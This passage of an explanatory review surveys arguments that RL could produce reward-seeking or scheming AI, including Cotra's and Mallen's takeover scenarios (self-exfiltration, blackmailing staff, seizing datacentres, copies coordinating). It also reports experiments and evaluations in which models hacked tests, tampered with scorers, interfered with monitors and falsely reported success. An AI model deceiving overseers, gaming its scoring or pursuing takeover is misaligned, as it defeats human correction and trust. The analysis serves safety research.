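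Byrnes uses "scheming" more broadly than Mallen does. He counts any AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to do something terrible, even if it ultimately wants reward. His argument therefore can't show which of the aims Mallen distinguishes a model will have.

Suppose that developers penalise an AI whenever they catch it stealing, but some thefts go unnoticed. The rule "don't get caught stealing" then fits the AI's experience perfectly, unlike "don't steal", and Byrnes argues that training will favour that rule over time. Ngo and colleagues make a similar point about penalties that reward subtler misbehaviour. They mention simulated organisms that evolved to recognise when researchers were testing them, and behaved well only until the test was over.

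The size of this effect depends on how well the AI can tell when overseers would notice it breaking a rule. Suppose following the rule earns 0.8, breaking it earns 1 if nobody notices and 0 if somebody does, and overseers would notice 90% of the time. An AI that always follows the rule averages 0.8, while one that breaks it only when nobody would notice averages 0.82. But if the second AI misjudges more than about 3% of the cases where overseers would notice, it averages less than 0.8. If overseers would notice 99% of the time, that threshold falls to about one case in 400. In this example, training favours honesty in weaker models and sneakiness in models that judge their overseers extremely well, which Byrnes expects very powerful AIs to be able to do.

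One objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them". Byrnes replies that RL programs already learn such exceptions. A program that plays Pac-Man can learn that touching ghosts is bad except when they turn blue.

Another objection is that developers could set traps that look like safe opportunities to misbehave, and penalise the AI for falling into them. Byrnes thinks this would teach the AI to recognise traps. A prisoner who has suffered for several failed escapes still wants to leave, and would go if a riot left the gates open. The comparison assumes an existing desire to escape, which the prisoner had before he was imprisoned, but an AI would have to acquire its desire to break rules during training, from the times it broke them and nobody noticed.

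Byrnes imagines the AI getting from there to takeover by secretly sending a copy of itself onto the internet. The copy could gather money and computing power and use them to help the original with almost anything it wants. If the original wants reward, the copy could blackmail the laboratory's staff into setting the original's reward to the maximum.

Byrnes's argument is much weaker for today's language models than his title suggests. He says it isn't airtight, because RL doesn't always find a strategy that would earn more reward. He mostly has in mind a future AI that plans the way he thinks human brains do, and he would extend the argument to language models only if their competence came overwhelmingly from RL. He thinks most of their abilities still come from pretraining and that RLHF makes only limited changes.

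He is more worried about RL with automatic checks, because models trained this way often lie and cheat. He thinks it might lead to serious scheming if developers take it very far, but that it probably hasn't yet. He also points out that developers may keep giving RL a larger role, which would dilute the good influence of pretraining.

### Observations that would tell the aims apart

Reward-seekers, schemers and bundles of habits can behave identically in training, so telling them apart requires a situation in which they would act differently. Turner's definition of a reward optimiser suggests making the model choose between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting reward. A model that reliably takes the reward, on many kinds of task, is pursuing it. Hard-coding the answers to a test is weaker evidence, since a habit can produce it. Exploiting a type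 of flaw that never appeared in the model's training would be stronger evidence than hard-coding.

A model's written reasoning is also hard to interpret. When a model writes that it wants a high reward, it may mean only that it wants to do well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, add that a model's stated reasoning often doesn't match what it finally does. They test models by changing the models' beliefs about the scorer.

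The researchers make two copies of a model and train each to continue invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the scorer prefers one way of writing a Python loop and the developer's leadership prefers another. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy then writes loops in the first way 70% of the time and the second copy does so 20% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points towards the scorer's preference. The gap would be zero for a model with a fixed habit and negative for one that followed the leadership's preference.

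When Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run, before any safety training, the gap tended to grow over the run. But they point out that their definition of reward-seeking doesn't distinguish a model that values the scorer's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval for some further purpose. A schemer would also show a gap if it thought a high score would help it.

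Mallen's honest tests are meant to reveal reward-seekers in particular. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), he describes an experiment in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated computer system, then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum or misbehaves in another way. The AI probably understands that if it does either, the developers will see that something is wrong and may not release it.

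A reward-seeker that cares only about the current episode should take the offer anyway, because it doesn't care what happens to it later. A schemer should usually refuse because it needs to be released, and so should a model that wants above all to be selected. A model driven by a bundle of habits could accept or refuse, depending on the habits. A model with the intended motivations might accept simply because someone invited it to, so the test is more informative if taking the reward also means doing something harmful or unproductive.

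Even in an honest test, accepting the offer is also stronger evidence than refusing it, because a reward-seeker may refuse if it suspects a trick. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a model is a reward-seeker. A reward-seeker that trusts the offer would accept 95% of the time, and any other model 1% of the time. A refusal lowers the chance that the model is a reward-seeker to about 5%. If the reward-seeker instead suspects a trick and accepts only 30% of the time, a refusal lowers the chance only to 41%, although an acceptance would still raise it to 97%.

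Redwood Research thinks this distrust is quite likely, because the AI can't be sure that the developers won't interrupt it as soon as it accepts the offer, then train it not to accept again. Developers could try to earn a reputation for honesty or train the AI to be more trusting, but both might fail. If they trained directly against accepting, a reward-seeker might learn not to believe the offer, and the developers would learn almost nothing from its later refusals.

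## Whether a reward-pursuing language model would gain by taking over

Even if training does produce a language model that pursues reward, contrary to what Turner expects, the model might have no reason to take over. In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen applies his conclusion to agents that plan over the long term, but a language model usually receives its reward at the end of a single task. Whether the model would gain from a takeover depends on which reward it wants, how long it has to get it, and whether its copies want the same thing.

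### Cotra's scenario

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) gave the first detailed account of how the argument might apply to deep learning. She imagines a company called Magma that trains one large network, Alex, to do scientific research on a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video and to imitate people using computers. Magma then trains it with RL on many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, playing games and giving business advice. People supply much of the reward by judging its work.

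Cotra makes three assumptions. The first is that Magma keeps building the most powerful models it can and doesn't stop before they could defeat humanity. The second is that the training method keeps working as the models grow, until they can do advanced science on their own. The third is that Magma makes only the obvious safety efforts of testing how Alex behaves in everyday situations and training away whatever looks bad. She doesn't think the first and third are necessarily true, but adopts them to see what would happen without special precautions. If all three hold, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not.

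Like Bengio's AI, Alex doesn't need an experiment to find out where its reward comes from, because it deals with human raters all the time and Magma wants it to be good at machine-learning research. It can then play what Cotra calls the training game, making its behaviour look as good as possible to Magma and ignoring what Magma wants whenever that earns more reward. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, she writes, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding or playing down the fact that the Earth goes round the Sun. While people are firmly in control, playing the training game does limited harm, like the harm done by advertisers and ambitious employees.

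Takeover becomes a danger when Magma puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of the model to work on research. The copies design better chips and software, which allow Magma to run more and better copies. Magma's researchers can follow this progress about as well as someone from 1700 could follow a sped-up film of the next three centuries. They still give reward, but can judge only crude results, such as whether profits are rising. At some point the copies' chance of a successful takeover becomes high enough that attempting one has a higher expected reward than continuing to cooperate.

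What Alex would do at that point depends on what it counts as reward:

- If it wants a high number in Magma's records, it could seize the datacentre, edit the records and defend the building.
- If it wants certain people to enter a high number, it could take them hostage.
- If it wants those people to believe that it is doing well, it could control everything they see.

These are three links in the same reward channel, and control over people would secure any of them.

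Magma can't avoid the problem by always giving Alex full reward during training. RL strengthens whatever scored better than the alternatives, so if everything scored the maximum, nothing would push Alex to improve. In the simple calculation from Cohen's case, Alex gains on average from attempting a takeover when the chance of success exceeds the reward it would get by behaving honestly. If Alex averages 0.8 by behaving honestly, it needs a better than 80% chance, or less if it expects Magma to replace it.

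Cotra adds that if a takeover attempt failed, Magma's easiest response would be to give a large negative reward to the actions that led to it. She expects this to make Alex more patient, because Alex would learn to avoid any bad action that people could later punish, and a successful takeover would never be punished. Alex could learn to hold back by failing, whereas Cohen's agent holds back because it foresees that people would switch it off.

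Cotra specifies that RL trains Alex to maximise discounted reward up to the end of the current episode, but she later argues that a takeover would let Alex keep its reward high indefinitely. A model that cares only about the current episode would gain nothing from reward after it ends. For Alex to gain by taking over, either the episode has to be long enough to contain a takeover, or Alex has to want reward beyond it. In a footnote, Cotra accepts that it isn't clear exactly what maximising reward means once copies of Alex are at work in the world, but she thinks any plausible version would be bad for humans.

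Cotra also argues that the takeover doesn't depend on reward-seeking. Whatever the copies want, they would probably get more of it if people couldn't retrain them at will. Thorstad criticises this kind of argument because an agent can see that power would be useful and still have scruples about taking it. Cotra replies that scruples might limit the damage, but only a very extreme respect for rules would keep the copies obedient. She points out that ordinary people under another group's near-absolute control might rebel without being psychopaths. The comparison helps her only if the copies want things that people keep from them. If they mostly wanted to do their work well, they would have much less to rebel about.

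### Three things a fitness-seeker might want

Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* post for Redwood Research distinguishes several aims that Cotra groups under "maximise reward". Each would make a model score well in training, but they give it different reasons to take over.

An ordinary reward-seeker, meaning a model that seeks reward on the episode, gains from a takeover only if the takeover can affect the reward for its current actions before training uses that reward.

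A model that seeks return on the action has a narrower aim. It chooses each action only to increase that action's return, meaning the later rewards that training credits to it. With one undiscounted reward at the end of a task, as in most language-model training, every action has the same return, so the model behaves exactly like one that seeks reward on the episode. Their behavior diverges if training treats actions within a task differently, for example by capping how much a single update can strengthen each one. Mallen thinks the narrower aim might be safer, because nobody can take over the world in one action. He also thinks this aim is less plausible if an action is a single token, since the model would have little room to work out the return on each token.

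A model that seeks influence on deployment wants developers to choose and use it, and it will sacrifice reward if a high score would reveal its aim. It also has a more direct reason to take over than a reward-pursuing model does, because developers can replace it as long as they are in charge, but nobody could if it had total power. Mallen thinks such a model might do nothing dangerous until it was confident of winning.

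Influence-seekers resemble schemers, and Mallen distinguishes the two mainly by how far ahead they look. An influence-seeker cares about the current round of selection or the current period of use, whereas a schemer might care about the next century. *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses "schemer" only for AIs that want high reward as a means to power, since an AI could seek reward for other reasons. In one of the paper's examples, an AI works for high reward because it wants its designers to get raises.

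The difference in horizon may not last. Mallen notes that a released influence-seeker already has most of the influence it can get in the near term, so even a slight interest in the longer term could begin to determine what it does. If developers notice a reward-seeker and train against the behavior that exposed it, they may accidentally produce an influence-seeker that aims to survive their checks. Cotra's story about patience describes a similar process, but in Mallen's version developers know something is wrong and use the models anyway because the work is so valuable.

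### Why episode length matters so much

A low discount factor (γ) can remove the incentive to take over. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 a step honestly, and that 1,000 steps of secret preparation would let it earn the full 1 a step from then on. The takeover is worth an extra 0.1 a step, starting 1,000 steps from now:

present value = 0.1 × γ¹⁰⁰⁰ / (1 − γ).

| Discount factor (γ) | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away | Value now of the extra reward |
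|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 905 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent wouldn't give up even a thousandth of one step's reward to take over, even if success were certain, but with a discount factor of 0.9999 it would give up about a thousand steps' reward.

Developers usually train language models without discounting, so discounting does not deter a slow takeover. The length of the episode still limits which plans can increase the agent's reward. If the agent needs 10,000 steps to take over and its reward arrives after 1,000, the takeover comes too late to help. If the episode lasts 100,000 steps, the agent has time to take over, and the final reward matters as much at the first step as at the last.

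An episode consists of the actions that share a reward, which may make up more or less than one conversation, so its end is not always easy to find. Suppose a coding agent finishes its work, and training then gives it a separate reward for admitting any cheating. The admission is its own episode, although it appears in the same transcript. If 50 transcripts share one reward, they all belong to the same episode. The model's behaviour depends on how long it thinks its episode is. A model that believes its reward depends on months of work by a whole group of agents has much more time to plan than one that expects a score for its next answer.

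Even with enough time, a model that cares only about the episode has an easier option than taking over. Cohen's agent can't just edit its reward, because people would find the edit and undo it, but this model doesn't mind if people find the edit after training has used the score. Suppose a coding agent would earn a reward of 0.7 by honest work. If it quietly edited the scorer, it would have a 95% chance of getting 1 before anyone noticed, and would otherwise get 0. It should edit the scorer unless a takeover had a better than 95% chance of succeeding within the episode.

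Now suppose the developers inspect each result before using the score, which cuts the chance that the edit works to 30%. Honest work becomes a better choice than the edit, but the chance of success that would make a takeover worthwhile falls from 95% to 70%. The inspection is a clear improvement if the agent's chance of taking over is far below 70%. If its chance is near 70% or higher, the inspection makes a takeover relatively more attractive, because cheating is less likely to work.

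Training during use could greatly lengthen the episode. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen considers developers who reward each action by its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment. A model trained this way might treat the entire deployment as its current task. It might also be responsible for much of the company's code, including the code that trains it. Mallen thinks it could be hard to stop a capable model from subtly altering its training to reinforce its own habits.

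Frequent updates alone wouldn't have this effect, because the length of the period a reward covers matters more than how often the weights change. Cursor updates its Composer model several times a day, but if each reward covers one user's session, the episode is still that session.

### Copies of a model may not share a goal

If each copy of Alex wants reward for its own episode, the copies don't have a common goal, even though their weights are identical. They are like two salespeople on commission, neither of whom earns anything from the other's sales. In Mallen's account, one reward-seeking copy would report another if it received reward for doing so. Cotra writes about the copies as a civilisation with common interests, which would be right if they all wanted the same state of the world, such as one with as many paperclips as possible.

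He calls two actions terminal allies if they work for the same final outcome without a deal. All the actions in an episode are allies if the model seeks reward on the episode, but each action is allied only with itself if the model seeks return on the action. If a takeover needed more work than fits in one episode, copies of the model would need some other reason to cooperate.

One of the two obstacles Mallen describes is that each copy would rather let the others take the risk. Suppose a joint takeover has a 95% chance of success, whether or not any one copy joins in, and everyone then gets a reward of 1. If it fails, the copies that joined get 0, and the rest keep the 0.9 they earn honestly. The expected reward is 0.95 for joining and 0.995 for staying out. Every copy therefore stays out and the takeover never starts, although a joint attempt would have raised each copy's expected reward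 from 0.9 to 0.95.

The copies could solve this by rewarding only those that helped. Staying out would then be worth 0.9, and joining would be the better choice. But this leads to the other obstacle, that the copies in control at the end no longer need help and would gain no reward themselves by rewarding the helpers. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker, after an imagined traveller stranded in the desert who promises to pay a driver on reaching town. Once in town, a purely selfish traveller has no reason to pay, so a driver who foresees this won't stop.

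Mallen finds these obstacles only mildly reassuring, because a copy that controlled the reward system could easily give a high reward to millions of others. Even a slight regard for them, or a habit of keeping promises that are easy to keep, would be enough to make it do so. He also admits that the winners might misjudge who had helped, so copies would still be somewhat tempted not to join in. Some training methods score an attempt relative to other attempts at the same task, and these might produce models that try to outscore their copies, which would make cooperation harder.

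This part of the analysis will depend on evidence about real agents. For example, in the July 2026 attack, OpenAI's agents developed what Cotra and her fellow investigators called a universal cheat.

### After release, when no reward arrives

Cotra assumes that Magma keeps training Alex after releasing it. Developers often don't do this, and a reward-seeker whose weights no longer change has no reward to seek. Mallen thinks it is unclear how such a model would behave, and he discusses several possibilities.

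The model might act as if it were still in training, even if it were 99% sure that developers had released it. Its actions can earn reward only if it is still in training, so a pure reward-seeker would ignore the other possibility. Mallen calls this conditioning on being in training. RL gives some reason to expect it, because a model that stops pursuing reward whenever it wrongly believes it has left training will score lower than one that never stops. But this pressure is weak if no situation in training looks as much like real use as real use does.

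A model of this type might be fairly safe when it had a chance to take over. It would reason as though the chance were part of a training exercise, in which declining might well earn the highest score. It would still have reason to seize control if it thought it could reach the real scoring process from inside the exercise.

The model might instead give its desire for reward less weight as it became more confident that it had been released. At 99% confidence, its other motives would determine most of its behavior. Some of these could be good, left over from pretraining or taught by developers, and the model would then behave better after release than it did in training. A slight interest in long-term power would also have more influence. The outcome depends on motives that had little effect on the model's scores, so developers could learn little about them from its training record.

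The model might also reconsider what it wants. In Mallen's example, a model sees that its own work has transformed its surroundings, and it knows that nobody is training it. The goal "make the reward high" no longer describes anything it can do. An intelligent agent would notice that a great deal depends on how it replaces that goal, and Mallen thinks such reflection could lead it to almost any goal.

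### Four routes to harm

Mallen thinks reward-seekers are safer than schemers in some ways. They are usually easy to satisfy, each copy mainly wants reward for itself, and they tend to misbehave early enough for developers to notice. But he describes four ways they could contribute to people losing control, only one of which resembles the 2022 argument. He thinks the four together account for most of the risk from misaligned AIs that aren't schemers.

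A reward-seeker tries to do well only where someone might check. Developers can check much of the work that makes AI more capable by running an experiment and seeing whether a score goes up. Research on safety or strategy is harder to judge, so a model can produce a convincing report that contains little of value. Companies that rely on AIs for both kinds of work could get real progress in capability along with false confidence about safety. This would be dangerous even if no AI planned a takeover, and Mallen thinks it is already a substantial risk, because current models hard-code tests and play down problems in their work. Poor work doesn't prove reward-seeking, though, since a well-intentioned model might also do badly at tasks for which it had never received useful feedback.

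Mallen sees one possible benefit in unreliable AI labour. It could give human researchers more time if safety depends mostly on their work during a slowdown in AI development.

**Drift towards larger goals.** One copy of the model might pick up an ambitious aim while it works, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it a very ambitious task. It could also hide a small failure, then hide the cover-up, until it had a great deal to lose if people found out. The copy could pass its aim to others through shared memory files, messages or code. Mallen thinks long-term aims would tend to spread at the expense of short-term ones, because a copy that wants only its current reward has no reason to recruit others. As an example of a trait that spread through what a model had read, he cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X. That behaviour is far from a plan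 to gain power, but it shows that a model's conduct can change after release without new training.

**Manipulation by others.** If developers can satisfy a reward-seeker with few resources, so can anyone else able to give it reward. A person trying to seize power could promise it a high score in return for help. An ambitious copy of the same model could make the same promise, which would help the copies cooperate. The promise would be easy to believe if whoever made it looked likely to win, since keeping it would take so few resources.

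In the 2022 argument, and in Cotra's, a sufficiently capable model takes control of its reward by force because it can't rely on people to keep providing it. Mallen shares some of the scepticism about whether wanting reward on one episode could motivate taking over the world. But he answers that people are unpredictable, especially when power is changing hands rapidly, so a model that could easily win might find force more reliable than trusting them.

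By the earlier calculation, generous reward with no risk of shutdown protects people only while the model is unsure that a takeover would succeed. Mallen's argument covers a model that is sure of success or doubts that the reward will continue. It requires only that the model think taking over is safer than depending on people, whereas Cohen's requires an agent that pursues ever smaller gains in security.

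Mallen expects the danger of models taking over by force to matter last. Poor work is already a problem, while drift and manipulation become serious when models can reflect on their motives and on who might reward them. Force becomes the main danger only when models have enough capability and access that it is the most reliable way to get even a modest reward. Mallen isn't sure that models at that level will still be reward-seekers. By then, competition and reflection may have given them larger ambitions, and AI developers may have found ways to shape a model's thinking directly, without selecting on its behaviour.

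He also describes a quicker path that doesn't need a model capable of winning outright. A reward-seeker might start an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company, just to explore without anyone watching. The copy would have a misdeed to hide and a place to think unobserved, and Mallen worries that it would go on to plan something worse. But he points out that an unobserved copy probably also thinks that nobody is training it, so it isn't obvious why it would work for the copy that started it.

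### Whether distant parties could buy its cooperation

Mallen extends the worry about manipulation to people or AIs that never contact the model. Whoever ends up in power could look through old records and reward the actions that helped them. Since this would take few resources, a model might expect such a reward and act to earn it.

Suppose a model expects a reward of 0.9 for doing its job. If it secretly helps some future ruler instead, there is a 10% chance that its developers notice and give it 0, so helping lowers the reward it expects from them by 0.09. If the ruler would later add a reward of 1, helping increases the model's total expected reward when it sees more than a 9% chance that the ruler will win and give the reward. If the ruler could add a reward of 100, a 0.09% chance would be enough. Helping looks this attractive partly because the calculation ignores everyone else who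 might win, such as the developers, who might stay in power and reward loyalty.

Whether a strict reward-seeker would gain from a takeover also depends on whether reward given later counts. Once training has used the score for an episode, changing the stored number has no further effect on the model. Whoever ruled after a takeover could put the old action through training again with a high reward, but that prospect would not motivate a model whose goals covered only the next few days. It would give the strongest motive to models that pursue reinforcement of their actions whenever it happens. Redwood Research counts such models as schemers when it compares the risks, because in practice they would work towards a takeover.

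A ruler could get round the time limit by running many simulations of the model's past situation and rewarding the copies that helped. If the model believed that 999 out of 1,000 situations like its own were simulated, it would expect the ruler to decide its current reward. Even a very short-sighted model could care about that, because the reward would arrive within the episode. But the model would need to believe that someone will run these simulations and to guess correctly what they would reward. Mallen considers the idea plausible but quite uncertain, and expects it to matter most in high-stakes situations, where many parties would want to influence the model.

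### The six assumptions for three kinds of system

Cohen and colleagues' argument applies quite differently to different kinds of language model. A chat model, as defined here, receives its reward for one answer and doesn't change after release. A long-running agent works with tools for hours or days and receives one reward at the end. A continually trained agent keeps receiving reward while people use it, possibly for the results of months of work.

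If a model already pursues reward, the third assumption needs no separate defence, because it rules out agents that take the designers' real goal for granted. The fourth also matters less, since a model that understands its training may not need a test.

The chat model has too little time and too few actions to gain by taking over, though Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that internet access could give it many more actions. The long-running agent has those actions, so whether it would gain depends mainly on how long its task lasts.

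The continually trained agent is the most similar to Cohen's agent. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticises a plan to build powerful AI by RL, and predicts that the plan would produce a system that cooperates only while doing so serves its own interest. But an agent that learned every day from one-minute tasks might never develop a long horizon.

| Assumption, for a model that pursues reward | Chat model | Long-running agent | Continually trained agent |
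|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It guesses well about where reward comes from | Largely holds, from what it has read about training | Holds, and it may be able to inspect the scorer | Holds, and it may help to maintain the training code |
| 2. It plans, and values information | Mostly fails, because the episode ends with the answer | Holds within the task | Holds, over months if its reward covers months |
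| 3. It has no overwhelming bias towards the distal model | Granted by supposition | Granted by supposition | Granted by supposition |
| 4. Testing is cheap | Mostly fails, but it may not need a test | Often holds, if nobody is watching closely | Often holds, and training may reveal what works without a deliberate test |
| 5. There is some way to take over | Very unlikely within one answer, unless many copies cooperate | Depends on its access and the length of its task | Most plausible, especially if all its copies share a reward |
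| 6. An advanced agent beats a weaker one | Has little chance to matter | Depends on how far its abilities outweigh people's head start | Also depends on that, but it has longer to overcome the head start |

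## Experiments on reward hacking and reward tampering in language models

Researchers can test early steps in the takeover argument, starting with whether language models interfere with their own scoring and what else changes in a model that has learned to do so. They cannot safely test whether a model would take control from people to protect its reward. Most results so far concern reward hacking. The few on reward tampering come mainly from tests in which the altered score was never used in training.

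### From small cheats to larger ones

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and others tested whether a model that learns mild forms of cheating will go on to worse ones. They trained a language model on a sequence of tasks it could game, first through flattery and then in more blatant ways. They then gave it a task it had never trained on, in which it could edit the code that defined its reward, and it did so a small share of the time. Retraining the model to stop gaming the early tasks made this rarer but didn't end it.

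Training had never rewarded the model for editing that code, so it had learned something more general than flattery. It also understood the code well enough to see how to raise its score, which gives modest support to Cohen's first assumption, that an advanced agent will guess well about where its reward comes from. But the researchers arranged the tasks so that each led towards the next, and training never used the edited files. The experiment therefore can't show what a model would do after an edit had increased its reward, which is when Cohen's agent would start to protect that reward.

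Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) used training closer to what developers do. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with RL on tasks where those cheats worked, taken from Anthropic's own training runs. The model learned to use the cheats, and deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research all rose drastically, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero's 2026 survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Further training with RLHF removed the misbehaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

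These results only partly fit the takeover argument. A model that wanted only reward would have no reason to sabotage research that didn't affect its score, so the spread of misbehavior looks more like a change in the model's general conduct than a plan to get reward. Interference with monitors is more relevant, because an agent would have to do that to keep control of its reward.

When the researchers told the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour largely went away. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

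The invented network from the discussion of Turner's argument suggests how wording could have this effect. Suppose one computation favours whatever the developers want, with a strength of 0.59, and another favours whatever the scorer rewards, with a strength of 0.29. Because the tests are faulty, the model earns a reward of 1 by hard-coding the answers.

| Computation favours | Strength before | After the hack, if the prompt asks for working code | After the hack, if the prompt allows any way of passing |
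|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers want | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Whatever the scorer pays for | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

The action and the reward are the same in both cases. If the prompt asks for working code, the hack goes against the developers' wishes, so the update weakens the model's regard for them. If the prompt allows any method, the hack does as asked, so the same reward strengthens that regard. Rogero gives a similar explanation but adds that researchers don't understand the effect well and have found gaps in it. Anthropic's researchers recommend the method only as one defence among several.

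### Whether rules survive training that pays for breaking them

Thorstad's objection to the takeover argument depends on an AI having scruples about seizing power. Developers try to instil scruples by training a model to follow a written set of principles, often called a constitution. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a model still follows such principles when later RL training rewards it for breaking them.

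Researchers gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, a constitution with five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They trained the model on synthetic documents about the rules, then on example answers that followed them, and then with RL, using a judge that checked its answers against the rules. They then trained it on coding tasks with scorers that it could cheat.

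The experiment measured cheating with ImpossibleBench, a collection of coding problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Without the constitution, RL raised gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate from 3% to 38% on one part of the benchmark. The models with the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it during RL didn't reduce the cheating.

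After the same RL, models with the constitution still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks with an obvious scoring trick, such as a thank-you note graded by its number of grateful phrases. These tasks were very different from the coding tasks in training. A developer who checked for cheating only on tasks of this kind would underestimate how much the models cheat.

Models with the constitution also cheated in ways that were harder for monitors to catch. A possible reason comes from a parallel experiment, in which the researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests that had been turned into mathematics problems. The models with the constitution gave 92% of their harmful answers after arguing that their rules didn't cover the request, in one case because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model gave 34% of its harmful answers after arguing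 this way. RL seems to have taught the models exceptions to the rules while leaving the rules in place, much as Byrnes predicts for an AI whose overseers sometimes fail to notice a theft.

A small model with brief training in its principles may give up a rule more easily than a frontier model would. The result still gives some reason to doubt that a learned rule will keep its full strength through RL that works against it. Khursheed and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Jose and Stastny that documents describing hacking as acceptable don't prevent the wider misbehaviour once a model has learned to hack. Anthropic's experiment gave permission in the task prompt, which may be why it worked better.

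### Cheating by released models

Some models have also cheated without anyone deliberately teaching them to. METR, an organisation that measures what frontier models can do, tests them on long software and research tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to write fast code for a graphics chip. The scorer timed the code and compared its output with a correct answer. o3's code searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer and returned that. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip, so the code seemed to finish almost instantly.

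On a programming-contest task, o3 replaced the function that grades answers with one that always reports success. During training, this would be reward tampering in the strict sense. METR points out that a model gets no reward from METR's tests, so the behaviour can only be evidence of what the model learned earlier, in training that presumably resembled those tests.

o3 cheated far more often when it had more opportunity. METR found cheating in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks, and in every run on one task from another set, RE-Bench. Overall, cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, where the model could read the whole scoring function. Seeing the function makes it easier to exploit and may prompt the model to try, although the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

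Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this. METR showed o3 its own plan for the graphics-chip task and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention. It answered no every time. On some other tasks it reliably thought that its cheating was what the user wanted. METR also added instructions to the prompt for a different task and counted how often o3's first response planned a hack. Rogero reproduces the rates, which come to these numbers of runs:

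| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| Scientists will use the code in research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

The results for the other wordings differed from the original by at most three runs, too few to show that any of the wordings helped or hurt. Telling a model not to cheat after it had already learned to had almost no effect here, whereas giving a model permission to cheat while it was learning had a large effect in Anthropic's experiment.

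These tests are relevant to Cohen's first assumption and to the magic box, which he introduced to rule out problems caused by misunderstood goals. o3 could work out what determined its score, could tell on at least some tasks that this differed from what people wanted, and pursued the score anyway. But a habit of attacking any scoring code it can see would produce the same behaviour, even if the model had no aim beyond the task.

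By 2026, METR was also finding such behaviour in other companies' models. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to Rogero, METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, often by looking for ways to steal the grading rubric. Anthropic found that the same model sometimes worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key, succeeding twice and failing sixteen times.

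Rogero also describes Cursor's audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software repair benchmark. A second model judged that 63% of the successful repairs had retrieved a known solution. Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the rules allowed, and the 63% figure could be wrong if the second model misjudged some repairs.

Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same, except among Anthropic's Claude models. SpecBench, another benchmark, found less cheating in more capable models. However, Rogero reports from Thaman's tests that models that don't hack on standard tasks may start to on harder versions, so a low rate may partly reflect easy tasks.

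Coding agents also cheat when they are not being tested. The research organisation Transluce searched records of coding agents' work for real users, looking for cases where an agent lied about having succeeded or weakened a check on its work. In one collection, nearly 2% of the transcripts contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. These sessions do not affect reward unless the developer later trains on them. The agents may have carried a habit over from training, or they may have acted as if they were still in training, which Mallen suggests a reward-seeker might do after release.

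### GPT-5.6 Sol and the length of task it can do

METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. The estimate can depend on how METR counts cheated attempts. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that take people 16 hours each, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails the other two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40% and its horizon is probably below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is well above 16 hours. If METR drops the cheated attempts, the rate is 67%, but from only six attempts.

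Cheating made the June 2026 measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same software.

| Treatment of cheated attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
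| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five working years. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. The definition of cheating was also broad, covering any use of a disallowed method and any exploitation of a bug.

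Some exploits show a good understanding of how scores are produced. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that would reveal the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Both were attempts to learn what the scorer rewards, which would help with tampering. However, METR's account doesn't describe Sol trying to keep control of a scorer.

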